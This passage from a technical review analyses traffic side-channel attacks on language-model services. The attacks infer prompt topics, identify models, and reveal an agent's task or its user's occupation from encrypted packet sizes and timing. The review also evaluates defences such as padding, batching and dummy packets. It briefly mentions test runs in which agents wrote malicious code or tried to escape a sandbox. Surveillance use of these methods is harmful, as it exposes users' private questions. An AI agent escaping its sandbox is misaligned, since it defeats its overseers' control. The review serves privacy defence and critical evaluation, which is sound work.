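With r at 10,000, even a tiny f has a large effect, so the projection depends on how precisely the test could measure f, and therefore on how many unrelated conversations it included. McDonald and Bar Or do not state this number clearly, but one can calculate it from their table of projections. Four models have a precision of 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. If each raised one false alarm among n unrelated conversations, then 0.105 = 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/n), and n is about 2,350. One fifth of the 11,716 unrelated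 questions is 2,343, which also gives 10.5 per cent after rounding. With that n, three and four false alarms would give 3.8 and 2.8 per cent, and both figures appear in the table.

The AUPRC results also point to 2,343 unrelated traces. The test included 2,000 target traces (20 phrasings repeated 100 times each), which would then make up 46 per cent of the total. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 46 per cent, and the weakest attacks scored just over that.

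An attack that raised no false alarms in 2,343 conversations may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, one can ask which rate would produce no alarms only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)²³⁴³ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/2,343 ≈ 0.00128

This upper limit is 12.8 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. The table shows what precision would be with no false alarms, with one in the test, and at the upper limit. All figures are calculated from McDonald and Bar Or's published results.

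| Recall | No false alarms | One in 2,343 | 12.8 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 100% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 10.5% | 3.8% |

At 20 per cent recall, the test is compatible with a precision anywhere from about 1.5 to 100 per cent. At the lower end, an observer who watched 50,000 unrelated conversations and five about money laundering would catch one of the five and raise 64 false alarms. The test also could not produce a precision between 4.5 and 100 per cent at this recall, because a single wrongly flagged trace lowers the figure from 100 to 4.5 per cent. This explains why the projected precision for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini falls from 100 per cent at 5 per cent recall to 2.3 per cent at 10 per cent recall.

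A more generous reading of the data raises the lower limit on precision, but not enough to support the headline claim. If the attack had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions across the five trials, precision at 20 per cent recall could still be as low as 7 per cent. To show with the same confidence that precision was at least 50 per cent, McDonald and Bar Or would have needed about 150,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

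McDonald and Bar Or caution that their projections extrapolate from the test set to an extreme imbalance, that real traffic and topics may differ, and that "conservative interpretation is warranted". They add that the consistency across models suggests a genuine risk. This has some merit, since no false alarms at 20 per cent recall on 17 models should give an attacker more confidence than the same result on one. But every test drew its unrelated questions from the same collection, so the 17 tests provide much less evidence than 17 independent samples of what people ask.

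A precision of 1.5 per cent would still be useful to some adversaries. A conversation picked at random has a one in 10,001 chance of being about the target topic, and an alarm would raise that chance about 150-fold. An agency choosing people for closer surveillance might accept 64 mistakes for each success, though most of the harm would fall on the people it flagged by mistake.

### A narrow test or a lower bound

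The observer's task was easier in the experiment than it would be in real surveillance, because the target was a single, narrow question. Many of the 100 phrasings differ very little ("Is money laundering illegal?", "Isn't money laundering illegal?"), and most have the same answer, that it is illegal, followed by an explanation. Questions about a protest could concern its route, the law, first aid or the weather, so the replies would have less in common. McDonald and Bar Or say they have not yet explored a wider set of related questions.

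The background conversations also made the test easier, because a random sample of Quora questions contains few near misses, such as questions about tax evasion or insider trading, whose answers might look much like those about money laundering. In a real population, accountants, law students and bank staff would be the most likely to cause false alarms. An observer with a long list of forbidden topics would also need a detector for each one. With 100 detectors that each wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, about 1 per cent of ordinary conversations would raise an alarm.

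Each test conversation consisted of one question and one reply. Real users ask follow-up questions, and a chatbot's answer depends on what came before. The researchers recorded traffic from their own cloud machines, so they knew where each reply began and ended and had no other traffic to remove. They also collected the training and test traces under the same conditions, whereas a real attacker may train on one network and listen on another.

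McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve, because an adversary could do better with more training data, longer conversations, repeated observation of the same user, or better classifiers. They tested only the effect of more training data. For GPT-4o on Azure, they extended the collection to 121,111 recordings, with 9.4 unrelated conversations for each target. All three classifiers improved as the training data grew, and the one based on DistilBERT improved most. The larger collection would have allowed a much stricter test of false alarms, but they report only AUPRC for it.

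Repeated observation could help an attacker a great deal. With the pessimistic figures above, a recall of 20 per cent and 12.8 false alarms per 10,000, an observer could flag only users who trigger at least two alarms in ten conversations. If the errors are independent, someone who asks about the topic all ten times has a 62 per cent chance of being flagged, and someone who never does has a chance of about 7 in 100,000. With one such user among 10,000 others who never ask about it, precision would rise from 1.5 to about 46 per cent. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a bank's compliance officer who triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another. The observer must also be able to tell which conversations belong to the same person, which is easier for an internet provider than for a stranger in a café.

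Longer conversations could make the attack more or less effective, since they give the classifier more data but also more variety. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that varied traffic and network noise may make the attack less effective than in their controlled test. Their results are a lower bound on its effectiveness only if improvements to the attack outweigh these difficulties, and nobody has measured that on real chatbot traffic.

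### What happened when researchers tested website fingerprinting on real traffic

Researchers have argued about laboratory conditions before, in work on Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit by passing their traffic through three relays, mostly run by volunteers. Tor sends data in cells of equal size, but an observer near the user can still record the cells' number, direction and timing. In a website-fingerprinting attack, the observer uses a classifier trained on such records to guess which websites the user visits.

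Early website fingerprinting attacks were extremely accurate in the laboratory. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) summarises the objections that Juarez and colleagues raised. Accuracy fell sharply when users could visit a realistic number of sites, opened several tabs, used different browser versions or connected from elsewhere, and when the sites changed after training. *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang) uses a measure of precision that includes the ratio of unrelated to target visits. By this measure, the best earlier attacks did poorly when targets were realistically rare.

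Cherubin and colleagues ran the first evaluation on genuine Tor traffic. They trained their classifier at an exit relay, the last of the three relays in a Tor circuit, where the website's domain name is visible. Accuracy was above 95 per cent when the attacker monitored five popular sites, but below 80 per cent for 25 sites and below 60 per cent for 100. They concluded that attacks on more than a small set of sites were probably impractical.

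Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) disputed this in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. They argued that training at the exit handicaps the attacker unnecessarily, because the attacker sees only the domain there and has to treat all of a site's pages as one class. They instead visited the monitored pages themselves and combined these traces with real background traffic from a guard relay, the first of the three relays. The best attack, Deep Fingerprinting, uses only the direction of each cell. After training on visits from Australia, it detected 92.2 per cent of monitored visits from Canada, with a precision of 95.6 per cent.

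That precision assumes ten unrelated visits for every monitored one. With recall fixed at 90 per cent and 20,000 background traces for training, Shadbeh and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent and a precision of 80 per cent at a ratio of 100 to one. At Whisper Leak's ratio of 10,000 to one, the same rates would give a precision of about 4 per cent. When Shadbeh and colleagues observe fewer than ten false alarms, they use a standard formula, the Wilson score interval, to calculate an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, and report the precision at that limit. For Whisper Leak, at 95 per cent confidence and 20 per cent recall, this formula gives a minimum precision of 1.2 per cent, close to the 1.5 per cent calculated above.

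Attacks that rely on timing can fail when the network changes. Two newer attacks of this kind detected 96 and 93 per cent of monitored visits in the usual laboratory data, but 3 and 0.4 per cent when Shadbeh and colleagues trained them in Australia and tested them in Canada. Their detection rates recovered when the training data included both countries. This suggests that attacks on chatbots should tolerate a change of network better if they use record sizes rather than timing. Timing was the stronger evidence for Gemini, so an observer might have to collect training traces on a network much like the victim's.

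Separating a user's simultaneous page loads cleanly mattered less than critics had feared. A guard relay can do this by circuit number, which an internet provider can't see. When Shadbeh and colleagues removed the circuit numbers and divided the traffic by time instead, Deep Fingerprinting's recall on the Canadian visits fell from 92.2 to 90.5 per cent and its precision from 95.6 to 93.6 per cent.

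Age had a larger effect. In a separate test from a single location, Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell from 95 to 58 per cent within six months, and its precision from 98.5 to 83.6 per cent, as the web pages changed. Chatbot traffic can change more suddenly, as Carlini and Nasr found when their attack on GPT-3.5 stopped working within a month. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists practical drawbacks of traffic analysis, including that it requires a separate classifier for each provider and a capture point on the path, and that it only ever gives a probability.

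## Identifying models, agents and their tasks

Encrypted traffic can also reveal which model wrote a reply. If an agent (a program that lets a language model plan steps and use tools such as web search) is using the model, the traffic can reveal the agent's task. An attacker might want to identify the model to choose an attack that works on it, and a company might want to know which AI supplier a competitor relies on. Customers can use the same technique to check whether a service runs the model it advertises, which they can't otherwise be sure of.

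### Telling models apart by their rhythm

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest reseller that claims to offer its own advanced model but forwards every prompt to a well-known provider and passes back the answer. The reseller also blocks questions about the model's identity. The customer can still record the reply's network traffic and compare it with recordings from known models. Someone else on the network path could do the same, since the method needs no access to the text. The tool LLMmap does need that access, because it identifies models by sending them chosen questions.

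Alhazbi and colleagues first ran 16 small open models, with one to nine billion parameters, on a single graphics card. The average gap between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama model to 9.9 for the largest Gemma model, and it varied so little that the models were fairly easy to tell apart. When the server was in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average gap between packets rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and the variation was larger than the average. The researchers attribute this to network conditions. But delay alone can't lengthen the average gap that much, because tokens that leave every three milliseconds must arrive at the same average rate. The tunnelling service that carried the traffic was probably putting many tokens in each packet.

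A classifier trained on the raw sizes and gaps memorised its training data and did poorly on new recordings. The researchers therefore calculated 36 statistics for each half-second of traffic, such as the packet rate, the irregularity of the gaps and the correlation between size and timing. They then tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through the companies' websites. They trained the classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and scored it by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

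F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 85 per cent on traffic from a different day, 74 per cent on traffic from another country and 71 per cent on traffic through a VPN. When it made an error, it usually mistook one model for another from the same company. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test was closed-world, meaning that all the traffic came from models the classifier had been trained to recognise.

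### A larger test on one server

Pouryousef and colleagues ran all the models in their September 2026 benchmark on their own server, although its title refers to cloud services. They used ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters and wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summarisation, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They sent every prompt to every model 100 times, which produced 60,000 interactions. They calculated 168 statistics from each trace and gave them to a random forest classifier.

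They also recorded teams of agents at work. The abstract gives higher figures for all three kinds of inference than the detailed results do.

| What the observer infers | Random guessing | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models replied | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six categories the prompt belongs to | 16.7% | 76.7% | 65.1% from all traffic, 67.4% from responses alone |
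| Which of ten kinds of task a team of agents is doing | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0%, depending on how the team is organised |

The introduction repeats the higher figures, but Pouryousef and colleagues don't say which experiments produced them. The lower figures are safer to rely on because they come with a description of the test. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites the 97.7 per cent figure.

The 95.7 per cent result came from 600 traces, one for each pairing of model and prompt. The researchers trained the classifier on 48 prompts, tested it on the other 12, and repeated this until every prompt had been used in a test. The classifier therefore had to recognise a model from its answer to an unfamiliar question. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 92.2 per cent as the number of candidate models rose from 5 to 20. It fell further, to between 70 and 89 per cent, when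 the researchers reworded the prompts or changed the temperature after training.

### Why bursts matter so much

In this benchmark, a burst is an unbroken run of packets that carry content in the same direction. It ends when the other side sends some content of its own. Suppose the user's device sends 640 bytes, receives packets of 300 and 90, sends 80, and then receives 103, 105, 103 and 109. The trace has four bursts, of 640, 390, 80 and 420 bytes. If a burst runs from packet i to packet j, its duration is

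D = tⱼ − tᵢ

Pouryousef and colleagues used the number, size and duration of the bursts and the gaps between them. They trained the classifier on each group of statistics alone, then on everything except that group.

| Group | Number of statistics | Accuracy alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
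| Ordering | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

The classifier loses accuracy without the burst statistics, but almost none without either the packet-size or the timing statistics, because burst statistics combine size with timing. Burst statistics may also help more partly because they outnumber packet-size statistics by more than three to one.

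Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the traffic identifies the whole serving system, including the model's training, its tokenizer and the software that sends out its text, and not just the model's architecture. Two of the ten models share the same 14-billion-parameter base, one of them with further training in science, and the classifier correctly identified 100 per cent of one model's traces and 96.7 per cent of the other's. It most often confused a Phi model with a Llama model, which have different architectures.

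One of their observations suggests that the software may matter a great deal. The smallest burst in a reply was nearly constant in size for each model, but the ten models had eight different sizes between them. They suggest that the size could reflect how the server streams or ends a reply, or the metadata it adds. For example, if the server included the model's name in a message, the message's size would depend on the length of the name. They ran the server, so they could have checked this, but they don't report doing so. If the differences do come from something like this, an observer might do much worse against a provider that wraps all its models' output in the same way.

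### Measuring the leak in bits

A classifier's accuracy depends partly on the classifier, so Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated how much information the traffic contains. Before seeing any traffic, an observer who considers ten models equally likely has an uncertainty of

H(M) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits

where M is the model. The mutual information between the model and the traffic statistics X is the amount by which seeing X reduces that uncertainty:

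I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

To estimate it, they used a method from research on website fingerprinting. They worked out the distributions of 59 response statistics for each model, discarded statistics that largely duplicated others, and calculated how far the rest narrowed down the model. Statistics on the number of bytes in each burst revealed 3.02 of the 3.32 bits, which leaves the equivalent of choosing between about 1.2 equally likely models. The gaps between packets revealed 1.68 bits, which leaves the equivalent of about three.

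Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. For ten models, it states that

H(M | X) ≤ h₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂ 9

where Pₑ is the probability of a wrong guess and h₂(Pₑ) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. If 0.30 bits remain, Pₑ must be at least about 3 per cent, so no classifier that uses only the burst-byte statistics can be right more than about 97 per cent of the time. The random forest reached 86.9 per cent with them. For the gaps between packets the limit is about 74 per cent, and the random forest reached 59.4.

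The inequality gives an upper bound, and an attack may fall well short of it. The bound also depends on the mutual information estimate, which assumes that the statistics are independent once the model is known. Burst statistics tend to overlap, so the estimate of 3.02 bits may be too high. Even so, the estimate and the classifier both rank bursts well ahead of timing, so the importance of bursts is less likely to be a quirk of the random forest.

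### Recognising the kind of request

Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to test whether traffic reveals the category of a prompt. The size of the request revealed a lot about the category. The median summarisation request was 1,388 bytes because it included the text to summarise, while the medians for the other categories were between 78 and 283 bytes. A classifier given only the requests identified the category correctly 51.7 per cent of the time.

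A real observer could use this clue, but it would fail if someone pasted a long program into a coding question. The researchers therefore focused on the responses and reached 67.4 per cent with 22 statistics, slightly better than the 65.1 per cent they reached with all 168, perhaps because the request sizes made the classifier less accurate on new prompts. Code and mathematics were the hardest to separate, since answers to both tend to come in several steps at a similar pace.

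The test's 60,000 interactions contain only 60 different prompts, and each round of testing used an average of two per category. Sending a prompt 100 times shows how much a model's replies vary, but gives little indication of how it would answer the range of coding questions that other people might ask. The results differed considerably between models, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

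An authority might be most interested in the adversarial requests, which try to get a model to misbehave. When these made up a sixth of the traffic, the classifier found 71 per cent of them, and 66 per cent of what it flagged was adversarial. If they made up one conversation in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 per cent of what it flagged would be adversarial.

### Teams of agents

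For the third part of the benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working together on tasks such as bargaining, fixing software, clinical reasoning and contract analysis. The agents were arranged either in a star, where a central planner assigns the work and combines the results, or in a graph, where every agent can talk to every other. The observer sees the encrypted traffic between the agents and the language model, but not the messages between agents.

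With all 247 statistics, the classifier identified the kind of task 85.3 per cent of the time for graph teams and 86.0 per cent for star teams. The most useful statistic in both cases measured how much text the agents sent in their larger requests to the model. This may partly reflect the test's design, because most of the ten kinds of task came from separate collections, each with its own way of writing a task. Without the statistics that measured size, accuracy fell to 54.0 per cent for graph teams and 58.7 per cent for star teams. These lower results, still more than five times as good as guessing, are better evidence that the pattern of work itself is visible.

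An observer may be able to see only some of the agents, for example if they run in different offices. From one agent's traffic, the classifier identified the task 66.5 per cent of the time for graph teams and 78.0 per cent for star teams. With up to four agents visible, it did almost as well as with the whole team. The team's arrangement mattered more. A classifier trained and tested on the same arrangement was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with only 52 per cent when it was trained on star teams and tested on graph teams, or the reverse. An attacker would need to know how the victim's agents coordinate, or collect examples of each arrangement.

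All the agents used the same small Llama model, and the researchers captured the traffic on the server's internal interface, so it never crossed a real network. Like the rest of the benchmark, this was a closed-world test with the runs already separated. The number of runs is also unclear. The abstract gives 2,838, but the data description gives 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain the difference or say which set they used for each result.

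### From an agent's identity to its user's job

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, an attack on commercial agents, and tests it on GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's store with their own instructions and tools. (Zhang and Deng's team is not the one behind NetEcho.) Using a tool gives the traffic a recognisable pattern. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the search and another for the summary. Creating a diagram produces some text, then a call to an outside service and a long pause.

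The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs, which together received about two thirds of all visits to the top 500. They asked each GPT to describe what it could do and to write requests a user might make, then refined these into 150 prompts. An automated browser sent the prompts while the researchers recorded the traffic, which gave them 7,311 traces. AgentPrint divides each trace into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each direction. A neural network then looks for patterns in these counts.

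| What the observer sees | F1, only the 50 GPTs | F1, other GPTs included |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to and from ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the user's traffic during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The second row is higher because some GPTs load material from other companies' sites or send users to them. AgentPrint also distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as generating an image or analysing a document, with an F1 of 0.924 according to the main text and 0.889 according to the appendix.

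Including other GPTs hardly changed the scores, but the data contained only 428 traces from them. GPTs outside the chosen 50 account for a third of visits even within the top 500. Zhang and colleagues also left out text-only replies of fewer than 500 characters and GPTs that behave much like ordinary ChatGPT. These would probably have been the hardest to classify.

Some GPTs are so specialised that simply using one reveals information about the user. Researchers used a language model to classify 12,432 GPTs by their names and descriptions. It classified 3,184 as directly revealing the user's occupation, 159 as directly revealing religious belief and 110 as directly revealing health status.

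AgentPrint profiles people over time by combining evidence from several GPTs. It uses a US government database that breaks occupations into work activities, and a language model to determine which activities each GPT could help with. Each GPT gets a score for every group of occupations, such as managers or medical workers. The attack adds up the scores of the GPTs a person uses, giving more weight to those used more often, and ranks the groups.

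The researchers tested this step without intercepting anyone's traffic. Language models generated 3,306 simulated users by producing a working day for each occupation and selecting suitable GPTs, while 49 real participants answered a survey about which GPTs they would use at work. The researchers then added errors to both sets of choices to match AgentPrint's accuracy at recognising GPTs. The attack's top three guesses included the correct group for 73.9 per cent of the simulated users and 69.1 per cent of the real ones.

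A baseline for those scores can be calculated from the published tables. Always naming the three most common groups would have been right for 52 per cent of the simulated users and for 33 of the 49 real ones, or 67 per cent. AgentPrint did almost no better than that in the survey. Its advantage was larger with a single guess, which was right for 46 per cent of the real participants, compared with 27 per cent for always guessing "manager". AgentPrint worked without information about which groups were most common, but 49 people are too few to settle how much a profile of this kind reveals.

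*Detecting Shadow AI* points out that traffic analysis doesn't show which user or program produced the traffic, so an internet provider that sees one address for a whole office could mix several people into one profile.

### Agents on the user's own computer

Many agents, such as coding assistants, now run on the user's machine and call a model in the cloud. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs of such agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out whether a network administrator could audit them without reading their content. An eavesdropper would have much the same evidence. They tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on five types of activity: building software, answering general questions, assessing scientific evidence, operating applications and misusing the agent for cyberattacks. The best method identified the type of activity 72.7 per cent of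 the time, compared with about a third of the time for always guessing the most common type. When identifying individual actions from a list of 47, the methods were right between 35.5 and 46.2 per cent of the time.

All 13 methods were more than 90 per cent accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones. But 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a method that never raised an alarm would also have been 90 per cent accurate. One method with 90.4 per cent accuracy caught only 15 per cent of the malicious runs. Four others caught nearly every attack on a website but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox. The traffic from writing malicious code looks much like the traffic from writing any other code, without the unusual traffic that an attack on a website produces.

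Running the model locally as well keeps the prompt off the network, but the agent may still have to browse the web. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 domains to research a single question. The passive observer in the study runs the same kind of agent on its own questions and records which sites it visits and when. It gives these examples to a language model, which then infers the victim's question from the sites the victim's agent visited. The inferred questions matched over 73 per cent of the originals' purpose and subject matter, on a scale the researchers designed themselves. Over several sessions, the observer could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

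Unlike Pouryousef and colleagues' observer, this one relies on domain names. Jeong and colleagues assume that it can read them from unencrypted lookups or from the first message of each TLS connection, and that the user has no VPN. The attack still worked when 40 per cent of the sites were hidden, so encrypting the names on only some connections would not stop it.

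## Padding, batching and traffic shaping against passive observers

Most of the attacks described so far work because a server sends its reply as a long series of small records. An observer can see the size and arrival time of each record, the number of records and the total amount of data. Many defences hide only one of these. A defence that defeats a classifier trained on sizes may therefore fail against a classifier that also uses arrival times.

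### Padding to a constant length

The server in the earlier example sends tokens of 3, 5, 3 and 9 bytes in records of 103, 105, 103 and 109 bytes. If it pads every token to 32 bytes, all four records are 132 bytes long, and an observer can learn nothing about the tokens from the record sizes. Total traffic rises by about a quarter, from 420 to 528 bytes. The observer still sees four records and the longer pause before the last one.

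Padding each token doesn't hide how many tokens each round of speculative decoding produces if the server puts all the tokens from a round into one record. For the earlier rounds of four, one and five tokens, the records would be 228, 132 and 260 bytes. The server therefore has to pad the content of every record to the largest size any round can produce.

Wei and colleagues tested this stronger version against their attack, which identifies a patient's question from a list of 50. They chose a constant size of 1,024 bytes because some recent systems can accept up to 128 tokens in a round. The attack's accuracy fell to 2 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

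The reported 230-fold increase in payload size counts only the text of the tokens, which implies that an average packet held about 4.5 bytes of text. With 100 bytes of overhead, the whole record would grow from about 105 to 1,124 bytes, or roughly 11 times. A service whose rounds never produce more than five tokens could pad the text to 160 bytes instead of 1,024, making the record about two and a half times its original size.

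The 2 per cent result applies to an observer who uses only sizes. In the remote test by Wei and colleagues, a classifier that used only arrival times identified 14.4 per cent of the questions, and padding does not change those times.

### Padding by a random amount

A server can also add a different random number of bytes to each record, which usually uses less bandwidth than padding every record to the maximum. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (March 2024) describes how the company did this after Weiss and colleagues warned it about token lengths. Cloudflare added a field called "p", which holds meaningless text of random length, to each streamed message. In the sample reply, the nine-character token " southern" comes with two characters of filler and the three-character token " is" comes with ten, so the longer token is sent in the shorter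 record.

An observer can't subtract random padding from a single record, but it can average over the many records in a long reply. Suppose the server adds between 0 and 48 bytes to each token, with every amount equally likely. Over 500 tokens, an observer can subtract the average padding of 24 bytes and estimate the mean token length with a standard error of about 0.6 bytes. The observer also knows exactly how many records the server sent.

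Wei and colleagues tested random padding of up to 48 bytes, and also tested sending the output of 20 rounds together. The table compares these defences with constant-length padding for three of the speculative decoding schemes they attacked, at a temperature of 0.8.

| Scheme | No defence | 20 rounds sent together | Up to 48 random bytes | Constant 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65% | 9.2% | Close to 2% | 2% |
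| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.2% | Close to 2% | 2% |
| REST | 100% | 52% | 27% | 2% |

Random padding made the text payload five to eight times as large, but in records with 100 bytes of overhead, an average of 24 extra bytes would increase the total size by only about a quarter. The padding protected REST least, probably because REST's unusually distinct patterns remain partly detectable.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against Whisper Leak, their detector for questions about money laundering. They again scored the detector by AUPRC and found that the defences had a much smaller benefit.

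| Defence | Service | Type of test | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft GPT-4o mini | Live traffic | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI GPT-4o mini | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected dummy packets | OpenAI GPT-4o mini | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers highlighted GPT-4o mini because it was highly exposed and unusually resistant to the defences, so these results are close to a worst case among the models they tested. To test padding, they collected new traffic from Microsoft's Azure service with the defence on and off.

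These results probably differ from Wei and colleagues' because the attacks were different. Their classifier used only sizes and had to pick one question out of 50, with 20 training traces for each. The Whisper Leak classifier also used times, had thousands of traces, and only had to separate one topic from everything else. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak comes from timing and from the accumulated sizes, which random padding blurs but doesn't remove. In their main experiment, classifiers using only times scored as high as 81.8 per cent on the same Microsoft model.

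### Whether a small drop can remove the practical risk

McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless judge that the padded service probably no longer poses a practical risk under current attack techniques. Microsoft, which employs both, says publicly that it has verified this for Azure. AUPRC fell by less than five percentage points, which seems a weak basis for that conclusion, but the metric can be misleading here because nearly half the traces in their main test were about the target topic.

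Their projections for a topic that comes up once in 10,000 conversations give the conclusion some support. When the attack caught a fifth of the target conversations, every model with an AUPRC of 97.1 per cent or more had a projected precision of 100 per cent. For the four models with an AUPRC between 90 and 94 per cent, it was 1.5 per cent or less. A fall in AUPRC from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent could therefore turn an apparently reliable detector into one that raises mostly false alarms.

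But McDonald and Bar Or published no such projection for the padded service, and their test was too small to measure very rare false alarms. They also tested only LightGBM against the padding, although their DistilBERT classifier had done better on the same Microsoft model in the main experiment. In that experiment the model scored 93.4 per cent without padding, about the same as the 92.9 per cent for the padded service in the later test. Scores evidently vary between collections, so the difference padding made within the later test is more informative than the final score. The evidence shows that random padding makes the attack harder, but not that it would stop a well-resourced observer.

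### Sending tokens in batches

Batching hides the length of each token without adding filler. If the server puts the four example tokens into one record, the observer sees 120 bytes and learns only that the token lengths total 20 bytes. Traffic falls from 420 bytes to 120 because the tokens share one wrapper. Batching also adds delay. At 50 tokens a second, a server that sends tokens in fives holds the first token of each batch for 80 milliseconds, which few people would notice. Larger batches make the text appear in visible jumps.

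To simulate batching, McDonald and Bar Or merged recorded packets that had arrived together, then combined the results into groups of fixed size. They concluded that batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. GPT-4o mini was an exception that they couldn't explain.

Results from the services that already batched tokens are less encouraging. In the main experiment, the attack still scored between 84 and 99 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Turbo. One possible reason is that a simulated batch always combines the same number of packets, whereas a real server might send whatever it has ready every tenth of a second. The size of each batch would then reveal how fast the model was working.

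Waiting for several rounds of speculative decoding adds more delay. At 60 milliseconds a round, sending 20 rounds together would update the user's screen only every 1.2 seconds, and Wei and colleagues could still identify half the questions put to REST. They also suggest the opposite approach of splitting each round's output into single-token packets and spreading these evenly over time. The server would have to limit the number of packets per round and hold any extra tokens for later, or the observer could count the packets. The researchers did not test this and expect it to add some delay.

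### Injecting dummy packets

A server can send fake messages between the real ones. The user's software discards them after decryption, but an observer can't tell which messages are fake if the fake ones have plausible sizes. This doesn't delay real tokens, which is why McDonald and Bar Or prefer it to sending everything at fixed times.

In one simulation, fake packets arrived at random intervals, on average twice as often as real ones, with sizes drawn from a distribution based on the model's real traffic. This typically made the traffic two to three times as large. The benefit varied widely. For a classifier that used only packet sizes, AUPRC fell from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent on xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 87.8 to 70.8 per cent on the DeepSeek model that Microsoft hosts. On Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose from 81.0 to 81.7 per cent, and a classifier that used only packet timing lost half a percentage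 point.

In a different simulation for their NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues inserted copies of existing packets at random positions and measured how often a classifier still picked the right topic from ten.

| Target and subject | 1% dummies | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API, medical | 98.6% | 98.0% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek API, legal | 94.1% | 93.9% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
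| GPT-based chatbot, medical | 90.5% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-based chatbot, legal | 90.6% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| vLLM chatbot, medical | 68.8% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| vLLM chatbot, legal | 87.0% | 77.1% | 17.2% | 13.0% |

They report that up to 20 per cent of dummies lowered accuracy by only 2 per cent on average. The vLLM medical result varied far more, with accuracy of 68.8 per cent at 1 per cent of dummies, 94.0 per cent at 5 per cent and 30.0 per cent at 20 per cent. More noise should not make the attack more accurate, so some of these changes probably reflect unstable training of the classifier. It is therefore uncertain how many dummies are needed for the defence to work, but a small number clearly does little, and doubling the number of packets lowered accuracy on all six targets.

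Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of padding, which left the attack with only the number of tokens in each group. The attack was then almost useless against the GPT-based chatbot, but it still identified the topic more than half the time for DeepSeek's chatbot.

### Sending on a fixed schedule

The server can hide both the sizes and the timing of records by sending records of one size at regular intervals. Suppose it sends a 132-byte record every 20 milliseconds, using a dummy whenever no token is ready. An observer sees the same stream whether the text is easy or hard to generate. This takes 6,600 bytes a second, which is very little for a home connection, but the total would be noticeable for a provider with millions of users.

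The loss of speed can be larger. If a round of speculative decoding produces five tokens at once and the schedule sends one every 20 milliseconds, the last token leaves 80 milliseconds after the first, even though the user could have had it immediately. A faster schedule shortens the wait but sends more dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or describe sending packets of uniform size at a fixed rate as strong protection that adds significant bandwidth and delay, but they did not test it.

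The stream also has to continue after the reply ends, or its duration will reveal the reply's length. The server could round each reply's stream up to the next ten seconds, which would still reveal its approximate length. Also hiding when someone uses the service would require sending traffic all day, or about 570 megabytes per user at 6,600 bytes a second.

Some systems try to balance privacy against overhead. McDonald and Bar Or mention OPriv, which uses mathematical optimisation to choose packet sizes that confuse an observer with little overhead, though its success varies with the type of traffic. They also describe NetShaper, which Amir Sabzi and colleagues presented in 2024. It runs on a machine between the application and the network, shapes the size and timing of traffic at regular intervals, and lets the operator choose the level of privacy.

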